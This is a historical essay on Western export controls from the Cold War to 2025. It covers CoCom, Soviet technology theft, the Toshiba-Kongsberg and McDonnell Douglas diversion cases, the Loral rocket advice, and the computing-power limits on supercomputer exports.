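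In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American agents supply some of the items on the shopping list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. If the Soviets found out, they would have to distrust everything else they had stolen. Weiss reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that faulty turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He calls the operation a great success that nobody detected. But it was his own idea, and outsiders have little evidence with which to check the results.

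After Vetrov killed a KGB colleague in a Moscow park, investigators discovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

### Where the numbers came from

The CIA published its assessment in April 1982, before it could reveal much of what Vetrov had supplied. The Pentagon's paper of September 1985 had far more detail. It was unsigned, but Robert Gates, the CIA's head of analysis, told one recipient in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the style might look familiar. If the CIA wrote both papers, they are not independent.

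| Estimate | Published by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors obtained over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents in 1976–80; Soviet industry used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Soviet records |
| More than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Soviet ministries' evaluations |
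| Intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of the most significant items | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Soviet ministries' judgement of significance |
| Collectors wholly or partly met about a third of requests each year | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Soviet records |
| Directorate T's officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requests | Weiss | Farewell documents |
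| Western equipment could make all the high-quality chips the Soviet military needed | Congressional Research Service | CIA calculation, assuming Soviet factories combined all the equipment |
| The Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in 1985 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | No stated method |

The two success rates probably differ so much because one covers all the collecting agencies in a single year and the other covers the KGB's officers over a longer period.

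Soviet records are good evidence of what arrived but weaker evidence of how much it helped, because managers who had asked for an item had a reason to exaggerate its value. The Pentagon paper concedes this but still treats the estimated savings as conservative. The benefits also varied widely. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented the findings, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that 27 per cent of the projects had skipped or shortened a stage of research. Another 66 per cent had reached a higher technical level, a category too vague to show how much they gained. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a radar.

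### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s West European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian natural gas to Western Europe. Their governments wanted both the gas and the work. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency and give it influence over its customers. CoCom could not settle the dispute because its members had agreed to embargo goods of military value but not to use the embargo to punish Soviet conduct.

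In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and Reagan banned American companies from supplying the pipeline. The ban also affected European companies, because the turbines for the pipeline's compressors used General Electric rotors. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company, had a licence to make the rotors. Under the new rule it could not deliver rotors it had made in France, even though French law allowed the sale and the company had signed the contract before the ban.

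Several European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to ship its compressors, and the Commerce Department responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, complained that the ban was costing British jobs. The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. The Europeans could also fairly complain that they were paying for the policy while American farmers were not, since Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981.

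Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet Union and strengthen controls on strategic goods, but France denied making any such bargain. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union. The United States could punish a European company by refusing to supply it, but the company's own government could order it to deliver to the Soviet Union anyway, and Reagan needed those governments for the defence of Europe.

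### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A submarine's propeller makes noise partly because small bubbles form and collapse on its blades. Precisely shaped blades are quieter, but cutting such large curved surfaces accurately takes a computer-controlled milling machine that can move in several directions at once. CoCom members had agreed not to sell these machines to the Soviet Union.

In 1981 a Soviet importer, Tekmashimport, working through KGB agents and trading companies, approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The order was worth about $17 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controls. Between 1982 and 1984 the suppliers also updated and adjusted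 the software at the Soviet site, the kind of continuing help that the Bucy Report had warned about.

The companies relied on false paperwork rather than a false customer in a third country, as Galeev and Sastry describe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Norway's trade ministry listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's listed the machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. CoCom had no inspectors of its own. If a national licensing office accepted a false description, the other members had no chance to object.

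The case became public in 1987, when many Americans were already angry about Japanese competition. That July, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Investigators then found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. The French government defended its own companies' sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the permitted limits, and that CoCom had not been working very well anyway.

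It is still unclear how much the machines helped. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the resulting submarines as untrackable by NATO's sensors, whereas Bown says only that they were harder to detect and track. One estimate put the cost of new tracking equipment at $8 billion. Another put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, notes that this figure rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. Neither figure measures how much quieter the new propellers were. Soviet engineers were also reducing noise in other ways, and the GRU had obtained a Western instrument for analysing submarine sounds. The machines probably made good propellers easier to produce, but they cannot explain all the improvement.

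A Japanese court imposed a fine of only $15,000. Toshiba dismissed executives, hired lobbyists and apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements. Congress imposed sanctions in a 1988 trade act but, as Bown rightly says, had weakened them. The import ban covered only Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg trading company, so Galeev and Sastry are wrong to describe the sanctions as a full ban on Toshiba's products. The parent companies lost American government contracts, with exceptions. The American military needed some of their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile.

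The act also allowed the government to ban imports from future offenders and sue them for the cost of restoring American defences. Bown notes that harsher penalties would make an ally less willing to add a new product to CoCom's list. The Cold War ended before anyone could find out whether this would happen. In June 1990 the members agreed to lift many of their restrictions, as the Heritage Foundation reported, and in 1994 they dissolved CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, includes Russia and lets each member decide on its own exports.

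### Did CoCom keep the Soviet Union behind?

The Soviet Union remained a military rival of the United States for forty years despite CoCom. Estimates conflict on how well CoCom achieved the more modest aim of keeping Soviet technology some years behind.

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. The Pentagon later put the lead at between four and six years in 1985, down from ten or more, which is hard to reconcile with a total lead of only two to five years in 1978. The figures agree better if Mountain meant only the part of the lead that controls had added. Mountain had a professional interest in his programme's success, and the officials who described a shrinking lead in 1985 had an interest in stricter enforcement.

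Other estimates of the Soviet lag are no easier to reconcile:

- Casey put it at about five years for microelectronics, down from ten in the mid-1970s, in the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984).
- A CIA report of 1986 put it at eight to nine years for the semiconductor industry.
- Western experts generally put it at five to ten years or more for information technology as a whole, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*.
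- Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that it had been 15 years for computers and microelectronics.

Part of the disagreement must come from people measuring different things, since a laboratory could make a few copies of an advanced chip years before a factory could make a million reliable ones.

Even an accurate figure for the lag would not show what had caused it. Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations* is a standard work on the subject, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it caused delay. James Noren, a CIA economist, later recalled that the agency had been consistently pessimistic about export controls, because allies often did not join them and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. In its 1986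 report, the agency called the controls only "possibly" a cause of the semiconductor lag and put more blame on poor Soviet production and management. A National Academies panel confirmed that the Soviet collection effort was large but could not yet judge what the recent changes in controls had achieved.

The best evidence that controls mattered comes from the largest computers. Under a policy that President Nixon approved in 1974, the United States refused to sell them to the Soviet Union even during détente. Weiss, who led the study behind the policy, reports that Soviet spies never obtained a supercomputer design and that Soviet engineers could not build such a machine themselves. Pentagon records show that Soviet collectors failed to meet most requests in any given year.

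Controls also cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in 1985, according to a National Academy of Sciences estimate reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology policy, answered that weaker controls would give the Soviets direct access to American technology. Nobody could say whether the controls were worth their cost without knowing how much they had delayed the Soviets.

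### The decision to copy IBM

The main rival explanation for the Soviet lag is that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Computers are the clearest example. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base their general-purpose computers, the Ryad series, on the IBM 360, the most successful American computer family. They copied its architecture, the basic design that determines which programs a computer can run.

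Copying IBM was reasonable in some ways. IBM had already shown that the design worked, so Soviet engineers could avoid many mistakes, save labour and use programs written for IBM machines. But the Soviet Union had designed capable computers of its own, such as the BESM-6, and copying meant waiting for IBM to finish its designs. IBM announced the 360 in 1964 and its successor, the 370, in 1970. The first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already replacing the model they imitated. Soviet engineers then asked the KGB for documents on the 370 and began copying it.

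The Soviets also copied chips. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers kept the American number in its name. Copying became harder as chips became more complicated, because a copyist had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master every step of production. The Pentagon's 1985 paper predicted that the overall gap in microelectronics would widen for this reason, although it had just reported that the gap was shrinking. That November, *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Gannes, 1985) also reported that the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind.

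Soviet institutions made poor use of the computers they had. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed disputes between ministries, slow maintenance, and officials' fear that people might use computers against the state. Organisations also competed for the same imports. Galeev and Sastry found a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Stopping production to install something new could also make factory managers miss their quotas.

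The Soviet military absorbed Western technology better than civilian industry did because it had first claim on money, equipment and good engineers. Poor absorption therefore explains the backwardness of Soviet offices and civilian factories more convincingly than it explains any delay in Soviet weapons. CoCom's main aim was to delay those weapons.

### What would separate the two explanations

The effects of the embargo are difficult to separate from those of the Soviet economy because each made the other worse. A factory that got a machine from a smuggler usually had to manage without the training, spare parts and repair visits that the manufacturer could provide to an open buyer. Some of what looks like a Soviet failure to absorb technology may therefore have been an effect of the embargo.

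How well Soviet factories used technology they could buy freely helps show whether the embargo caused the lag in computers. If they used it well, the embargo was probably a major cause. Hanson's work on the chemical industry suggests that they did not. Soviet managers bought Western chemical plants legally but remained dependent on foreign suppliers, and in one case they made a British exporter rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet in a 1975 survey 85 per cent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. These examples favour the economic explanation for the lag, although chemicals and photocopiers changed more slowly than chips.

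Historians could also compare the number of usable chips produced by similar Soviet factories, some with licensed Western machines and others with smuggled ones. If the factories with licensed machines did no better, losing the manufacturer's help can hardly have mattered. Production records from before and after the expulsions that followed Vetrov's disclosures would show whether losing a source of stolen equipment slowed the factories down.

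The available evidence supports Hanson's "probably", but not a particular number of years. CoCom made advanced computers and chip-making equipment harder to obtain and seems to have kept the most powerful machines out of Soviet hands, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from equipping a large military chip industry with Western machinery. The Soviet economy contributed more than CoCom to the wider gap in computing. A country with better factories and more freedom to innovate would have gained much more from the same stolen goods.

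## American aerospace firms in China, 1985–2025

The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's main target and much of the American arms industry's income. US defence spending fell by 17 per cent under President George H. W. Bush, and the 1994 budget cut it by almost another 8 per cent in real terms, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025). Aerospace companies needed other customers. China was a growing market for airliners and a cheap place to launch satellites, but its state-owned aviation and space companies also supplied its armed forces.

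### The Pentagon dinner of 1993

In the autumn of 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of 20 to 25 defence companies to dinner without telling them why. After dinner, his deputy, William Perry, showed them a chart of how many suppliers the Pentagon could afford in each of 16 categories of equipment. In seven categories it could afford only one. Norman Augustine, then head of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, described the evening in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023). He had coined the name "the last supper" the day after the dinner, when a reporter asked him what had happened.

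Perry let the companies choose their own partners, but the Pentagon offered to repay some of their restructuring costs. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Five companies now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contracts by value each year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

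The dinner probably sped up the mergers more than it caused them. Mullins notes that a Bush administration official had already told the industry in 1992 that mergers were inevitable, and cites research showing that defence mergers followed the general merger boom more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. But government support helped. Augustine recalled asking Perry to bring reluctant antitrust officials into line, and said they became more cooperative.

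Perry predicted soon after the dinner that most parts of the defence market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s size, in an interview reprinted in Aviation Week's *Forging Industry's New Shape*. This made foreign civil sales more important, especially to McDonnell Douglas, which built airliners as well as fighters and missiles. The company had nearly gone bankrupt in the early 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Probing McDonnell Douglas Deal With China* (1996). Its airliner business had also lost a net 35 orders in five quarters and was falling behind Boeing and Airbus.

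McDonnell Douglas could offer China factory work as well as aircraft. It had been building MD-80 airliners with a state company in Shanghai since 1985, so the defence cuts reinforced an existing strategy. The company also hoped that Chinese production would substantially reduce its costs (Los Angeles Times, *Douglas Pushes China Jet Deal*). In June 1992 it won an order worth more than $1 billion for 40 airliners to be assembled in Shanghai, with the prospect of up to 130 more (Los Angeles Times, *McDonnell Sells China 40 Jets in $1-Billion Deal*, 1992). Chinese factories would make about three-quarters of the airframe. The Bucy Report had rated this kind of sustained collaboration most effective for passing on know-how.

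### The machine tools from Ohio

McDonnell Douglas was also closing a government-owned plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 military transport and the Peacekeeper missile. The China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), which bought equipment for the Chinese military and many civil aviation companies, wanted some of the machinery. Prosecutors later said CATIC had first requested the machinery for a military project. The company's lawyers replied that the export licences "would not be obtainable", according to the court in *United States of America v. Robert Hitt*. CATIC then asked for help from Hitt, who directed the company's China programme.

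In September 1993 CATIC wrote that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the airliner programme. McDonnell Douglas later dismissed this as a tactic to lower the price, but it had much more to lose on the airliners than it could earn from the machines. That December CATIC agreed to pay $5.4 million for a package that included the 19 machines that needed licences and unregulated goods such as desks and shelving. Press reports often gave about $5 million as the price of the 19 machines alone, but Boeing (1999) valued them at about $1.4 million.

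Ten of the 19 machines were five-axis models, which can move a cutting tool and the metal in five directions at once to make strong, light parts with complicated shapes. Pentagon officials feared that China could use them to make quieter submarines, as the Soviet Union had done with Toshiba's machines. Such sales stopped needing CoCom's consent in March 1994, and McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences in May.

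GAO found in a 1996 review that the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had all at first objected strongly to exporting the machines or recommended refusal. The DIA calculated that the machines could make more parts than 40 airliners required. In July the press reported that China would build only 20 of the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas assured the Pentagon in August that it had a "firm binding contract" for all 40, although in May it had agreed in principle to change that contract.

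Commerce Department officials thought diversion unlikely because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the Chinese site for at least four years. They also noted that the machines were 9 to 26 years old and that foreign companies sold similar ones. Government experts answered that such machines last a long time and are easy to upgrade. McDonnell Douglas pressed for a quick decision, saying that storage was costing $45,000 a month. The Air Force began billing the company about $7,500 a month for the storage that September.

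On 14 September 1994 the Commerce Department approved the sale with 14 conditions, many copied from earlier licences. CATIC could use the machines only at a new machining centre, and only for McDonnell Douglas airliners. Because the centre did not yet exist, most of the safeguards could not work as intended.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Checking the buyer before granting a licence | The Commerce Department skipped the check because there was no factory to visit |
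| A written promise of civil use | American diplomats obtained it the day before approval, but warned that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre; Pentagon officials said they never received the warning |
| Storage in one place until the centre was ready | CATIC sent six machines to an aircraft factory in Nanchang and stored nine at two sites in Tianjin |
| Passwords, running-time meters and daily logs | These applied only after installation, and a meter cannot show what a machine is making |
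| Inspection by McDonnell Douglas | The company found the diversion in March 1995, about four months after shipments began |
| Inspection by American officials | They did not visit Nanchang because the Chinese government objected to such checks |
| Investigation of violations | The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation only in November 1995, after the Pentagon asked for one |

The Nanchang factory made attack aircraft and cruise missiles as well as motorcycles, and had no part in the airliner programme. McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion in early April 1995. Six weeks later the Commerce Department suspended the licences for four machines still in the United States, but it did not punish CATIC. In August McDonnell Douglas asked permission to leave the six machines at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles.

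Later that month Hitt visited Nanchang and found that the factory had put up a building around one of the machines, a huge press for shaping sheet metal. Workers had begun to reassemble the press, but it had no power. The Commerce Department refused to let the machines stay, and CATIC moved them to the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. The last pieces of the press arrived in August 1996, about 16 months after the first report. Managers in Shanghai told GAO that they already had two presses and no plans to use this one.

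Commerce officials said they had not investigated sooner because they could correct the problem through the licences. Prosecutors may have lost part of their case because of the delay. A grand jury indicted McDonnell Douglas, CATIC, Hitt and others in October 1999, but the courts ruled that prosecutors had charged Hitt too late, as the Los Angeles Times' *Export Case Ruling May Favor Boeing* reported. The five-year limit had started the day Commerce issued the licences and ran out about five weeks before the indictment.

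The penalties were small for companies of this size. McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, paid $2.12 million in a civil settlement, the maximum for the alleged violations, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws* (2001). TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary in California, pleaded no contest to lying about where CATIC would store the press. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity and Enters Plea* (2001) lists TAL's penalties as a $1 million criminal fine, a $1.32 million civil penalty and a ten-year loss of export privileges. The department suspended CATIC's own five-year ban provided it obeyed the rules.

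The Chinese government treated the affair as an ordinary purchase of used equipment. In *Absurd Logic*, part of its 1999 reply to a congressional inquiry, it said the machines were worn out and had cost 25 to 30 per cent of the price of new ones. CATIC had planned a machining centre with an American company, Monitor Aerospace, but the plan had failed for commercial reasons. CATIC had also leased the four best machines to Monitor in New York, and the government thought CATIC would not have done this if it had wanted them for military use.

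Part of this account is credible. Monitor's president confirmed the negotiations and said CATIC had shown him a site in Beijing. But Nanchang staff had helped pack equipment in Ohio, and the building around the press suggested the factory had been planning to install it for some time. The lease to Monitor was temporary, and after the discovery at Nanchang the American government would not let those four machines leave the country. Boeing maintained that McDonnell Douglas had believed CATIC's plans and deserved credit for finding and reporting the diversion.

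GAO concluded that CATIC had moved the six machines to Shanghai before anyone could misuse them. The inspection condition therefore had some value, because McDonnell Douglas had people in China and wanted to keep doing business with both governments. A refusal might have kept these machines out of China, but it would not have kept China from getting others, since Chinese buyers acquired 15 large five-axis machines from Western Europe between 1993 and 1996.

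McDonnell Douglas gained little from its Shanghai venture. The factory completed only two MD-90s before Boeing ended production of the airliner. China kept the experience and some of the production tooling, and later used them for its own regional jet, the ARJ21.

### Advice after a rocket crash

American satellite makers turned to Chinese rockets in the 1980s because there were not enough American ones, CBS News reported. President Reagan allowed the launches in 1988 under an agreement meant to protect the satellites' technology. It was harder to avoid helping China improve its Long March rockets. These are closely related to China's long-range missiles, and the DF-5A missile served as the booster for several of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a 2003 history of the dispute over the launches.

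In February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket tipped over at launch and crashed into a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village and the Intelsat 708 satellite, which Space Systems/Loral had built. China reported six deaths, but other estimates were as high as 100. Loral's competitor Hughes had lost satellites on Chinese rockets in 1992 and 1995.

Chinese investigators blamed the rocket's failure on a broken wire in the inner frame of the guidance unit that measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers refused to cover more launches without an independent review. China's launch company invited Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to chair a committee, and he recruited specialists from Loral, Hughes and European companies. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing, without an export licence or any American official present.

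The committee noticed that the Chinese explanation did not account for all the rocket's flight data. It suggested two other possible locations for the fault, including the unit's "follow-up" frame, and recommended tests to check all three. It also advised stricter quality control, more realistic testing of the electronics, and backups for critical parts. In May 1996 Loral faxed the committee's report to the Chinese launch company without showing it to the American government. A Pentagon export analyst learned of the report from a trade newspaper.

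After the tests, the Chinese investigators abandoned their first explanation and traced the fault to an amplifier that served the follow-up frame. Their change of explanation is hard to reconcile with Loral's public statement that the committee had simply agreed with China's findings. Loral admitted that sending the report without asking officials was a mistake but denied that the report had conveyed any significant technology.

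The benefit to Chinese missiles is less certain. At least three classified studies reportedly found that the advice had harmed American security. A 1998 government review concluded more cautiously that the report might have helped China find the fault sooner. The reviewers worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western specialists diagnose a failure and could use the same methods on any rocket or missile. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. The advice may have contributed to that record, but Chinese engineers may also have learned from their own failures.

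The Justice Department investigated the companies but brought no criminal charges. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million, including $6 million to improve compliance. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 civil charges covering the 1995 and 1996 failures and other matters (SpaceNews). Their $32 million penalty included $12 million in past or future spending on their own compliance programmes (Boeing 2003).

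### When satellites became munitions

In 1996, the year of the crash, President Bill Clinton transferred the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In February 1998 he allowed Loral to export another satellite to China while the Justice Department was still investigating the company. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996, but the company denied any connection between his donations and the approval. Congress responded by returning satellite licensing to the State Department, which treated satellites as munitions from March 1999.

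The new rules covered sales to allies as well as to China. American companies needed permission for technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers. Unlike the Commerce Department's rules, the munitions rules made no exception for foreign products with a limited share of American content, so a single controlled component could give Washington a veto over the resale or launch of a European satellite.

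A US export rule intended to keep American satellites off Chinese rockets helped a European competitor sell satellites to China. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and in 2007 China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on a Long March rocket.

The business American companies lost is much harder to measure. By one widely quoted estimate, their share of the world satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. By another, based on manufacturing revenue, it fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent in the years that followed. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated that they lost $21 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2009.

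These figures disagree partly because they count different things. Customers ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change a company's share considerably. The telecommunications boom also collapsed soon after the rules changed, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. American companies certainly lost some sales because of the controls, since foreign customers said they wanted to avoid them, but attributing the whole fall in market share to the controls overstates the damage.

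In January 2013, after about fourteen years in which the strict controls had covered allies as well as China, Congress gave the president back the power to take satellites off the munitions list. New rules in 2014 returned most commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department and made trade with allies easier, but kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there.

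### Avionics and engines for a Chinese airliner

In 2008 China founded the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) to compete with Boeing and Airbus. COMAC wanted foreign suppliers to work with Chinese partners on its first large airliner, the C919. In 2011 General Electric agreed to form an equal joint venture with the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state group that makes the country's fighters. The Shanghai venture would supply the C919's central computers. General Electric contributed its civil avionics business, including technology it had developed for the Boeing 787, which uses shared computers in place of many separate electronic boxes.

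General Electric said that the technology was civil and that it would keep the venture separate from AVIC's military work, but critics in Congress doubted that the separation would last. Their concern was reasonable because engineers can take general skills, such as writing and testing reliable flight software, to their next job without copying a file. McDonnell Douglas's inspectors could look for 19 machines, but it would be very hard for an inspector to establish where an AVIC engineer had learned a testing method.

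The C919's engines posed less risk of this kind because they arrived as finished products. They came from CFM International, General Electric's long-standing partnership with the French company Safran. In early 2020 some American officials wanted to stop the exports because they feared China would copy the engines. General Electric replied that copying them would be extremely difficult, and that China had already had some for years. President Donald Trump publicly opposed a ban, and the government granted the export licence that April.

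The exports stopped five years later for a different reason. In April 2025, during a trade war over Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which many American manufacturers needed. In late May the Commerce Department suspended some licences for sales to China, including those for General Electric engines bound for COMAC. The two governments reached a deal on rare earths in June, and in early July the department let the engine shipments resume.

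The risk of selling the engines to COMAC had not fallen in those five weeks. The American government had used the licences as a bargaining counter, as it also did with sales of AI chips. The threat was effective because China's replacement engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing. But using licences this way weakens them as a safety measure. If a buyer can lose its licence over an unrelated dispute, it has less reason to obey the conditions and more reason to pay for a domestic engine, even a worse one.

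## Export limits on computing power and encryption, 1990–2006

The machine tools that McDonnell Douglas sold to China were up to 26 years old and could still make aircraft parts, but computers became outdated much faster. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 was more than 30 times as fast as the American government's 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. Officials who controlled computers by their speed therefore had to keep raising the limit. In the same years they tried to restrict exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encryption software was even harder to control because anyone who had it could copy it.

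### How officials rated a computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they switched to a numerical limit, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The limit was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit CoCom had adopted in 1990.

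To rate a processor, an exporter started with the maximum number of arithmetic operations, in millions, that it could theoretically perform per second. The exporter then multiplied this by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits the processor handled at once. The adjustment was one-third plus the word length divided by 96, which came to 1 for a 64-bit processor and two-thirds for a 32-bit one. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at three-quarters.

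A computer with four 64-bit processors, each capable of 400 million operations a second, scored 1,300 MTOPS (400 for the first processor and 300 for each of the other three). A fifth processor would have raised the score to 1,600, above the limit of 1,500 that applied from 1994.

Exporters could calculate this rating without testing the computer or knowing what software it would run. But two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a particular job, because the rating largely left out how fast data moved between the processors and the memory.

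### Security plans and country tiers

The conditions of a sale depended on the destination. Under rules published in 1992, a buyer in South Korea or Sweden needed a security plan, while a buyer in Iran could generally expect a refusal. A plan might require 24-hour surveillance of the computer, limits on who could use it, and software that recorded its activity to allow checks for forbidden work.

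India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers disliked the restrictions and the price of foreign machines, so they built their own by linking processors that anyone could buy. They introduced the first of their Param supercomputers in 1992, and by 1995 more than 30 were in use, including some in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain. The restrictions may have protected the Cray from misuse, but they also gave India a reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

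In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, which GAO later described:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
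- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially no high-performance computers.

The limits on computing power for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years. Most of the later figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Circumstances |
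|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | The United States and Japan agreed on this definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The United States had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Military buyers had a limit of 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The military limit rose to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The previous rise was only seven months old |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Military and civilian buyers now had the same limit |
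| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton also recommended repealing the law that required the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The Bush administration expected much larger servers to become common |

Ordinary products kept overtaking these limits. When Clinton visited the computer company Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the supercomputer limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

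### Finding a limit that could work

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to derive the limit from evidence instead of raising it whenever industry complained enough. They argued that a limit was justified only if some important military work needed fast computers, hostile countries had the skill to do that work, and governments could keep the computers from those countries.

Their method began with the fastest computer that governments could not control. A computer is hard to control if it is small, dealers sell it, thousands are in use, and customers can add processors themselves. They assumed that a new model reached this point about two years after its release, when a second-hand market had developed. They also looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves. The lowest sensible limit was the speed of the uncontrollable Western machine or the home-built one, whichever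 was faster.

They then asked engineers for the slowest computer on which each military job was still worth doing. For example, a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the battle. The limit had to be below the computing power needed for the important jobs that ordinary computers could not yet do. The power needed tended to fall as programmers improved their software, while ordinary computers became faster. Once ordinary computers could do every important job, there would be no reason to keep the limit.

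In mid-1995 the fastest uncontrollable computers included Silicon Graphics' Challenge series. The company had installed several thousand and sold many through other firms. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and make it much faster by plugging in more processor boards. Goodman and colleagues put the uncontrollable level at about 4,200 MTOPS and expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

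One group of military applications needed computers rated at about 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. It included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images and using infrared sensors on ships to search for targets. Another group, which included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear explosions, needed about 10,000 MTOPS or more. Exports of Cray's 16-processor C90, rated at 21,125 MTOPS, could still be controlled because such machines cost more than $10 million and needed the manufacturer's help to install and run.

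A sensible limit in 1995 was therefore between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The existing limit of 1,500 was too low because it burdened sales of computers that a determined buyer could get anyway. A limit of 10,000 would have unnecessarily given up control over computers that could do the first group of jobs.

The administration's limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers was at the top of this range, but its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was well below it and could do little more than make those buyers find another supplier. Ordinary computers were expected to pass 7,000 in 1997, yet the limit did not rise until July 1999. Goodman and colleagues had recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year. They also forecast that ordinary computers would exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would be enough for the jobs that started at 10,000 as well.

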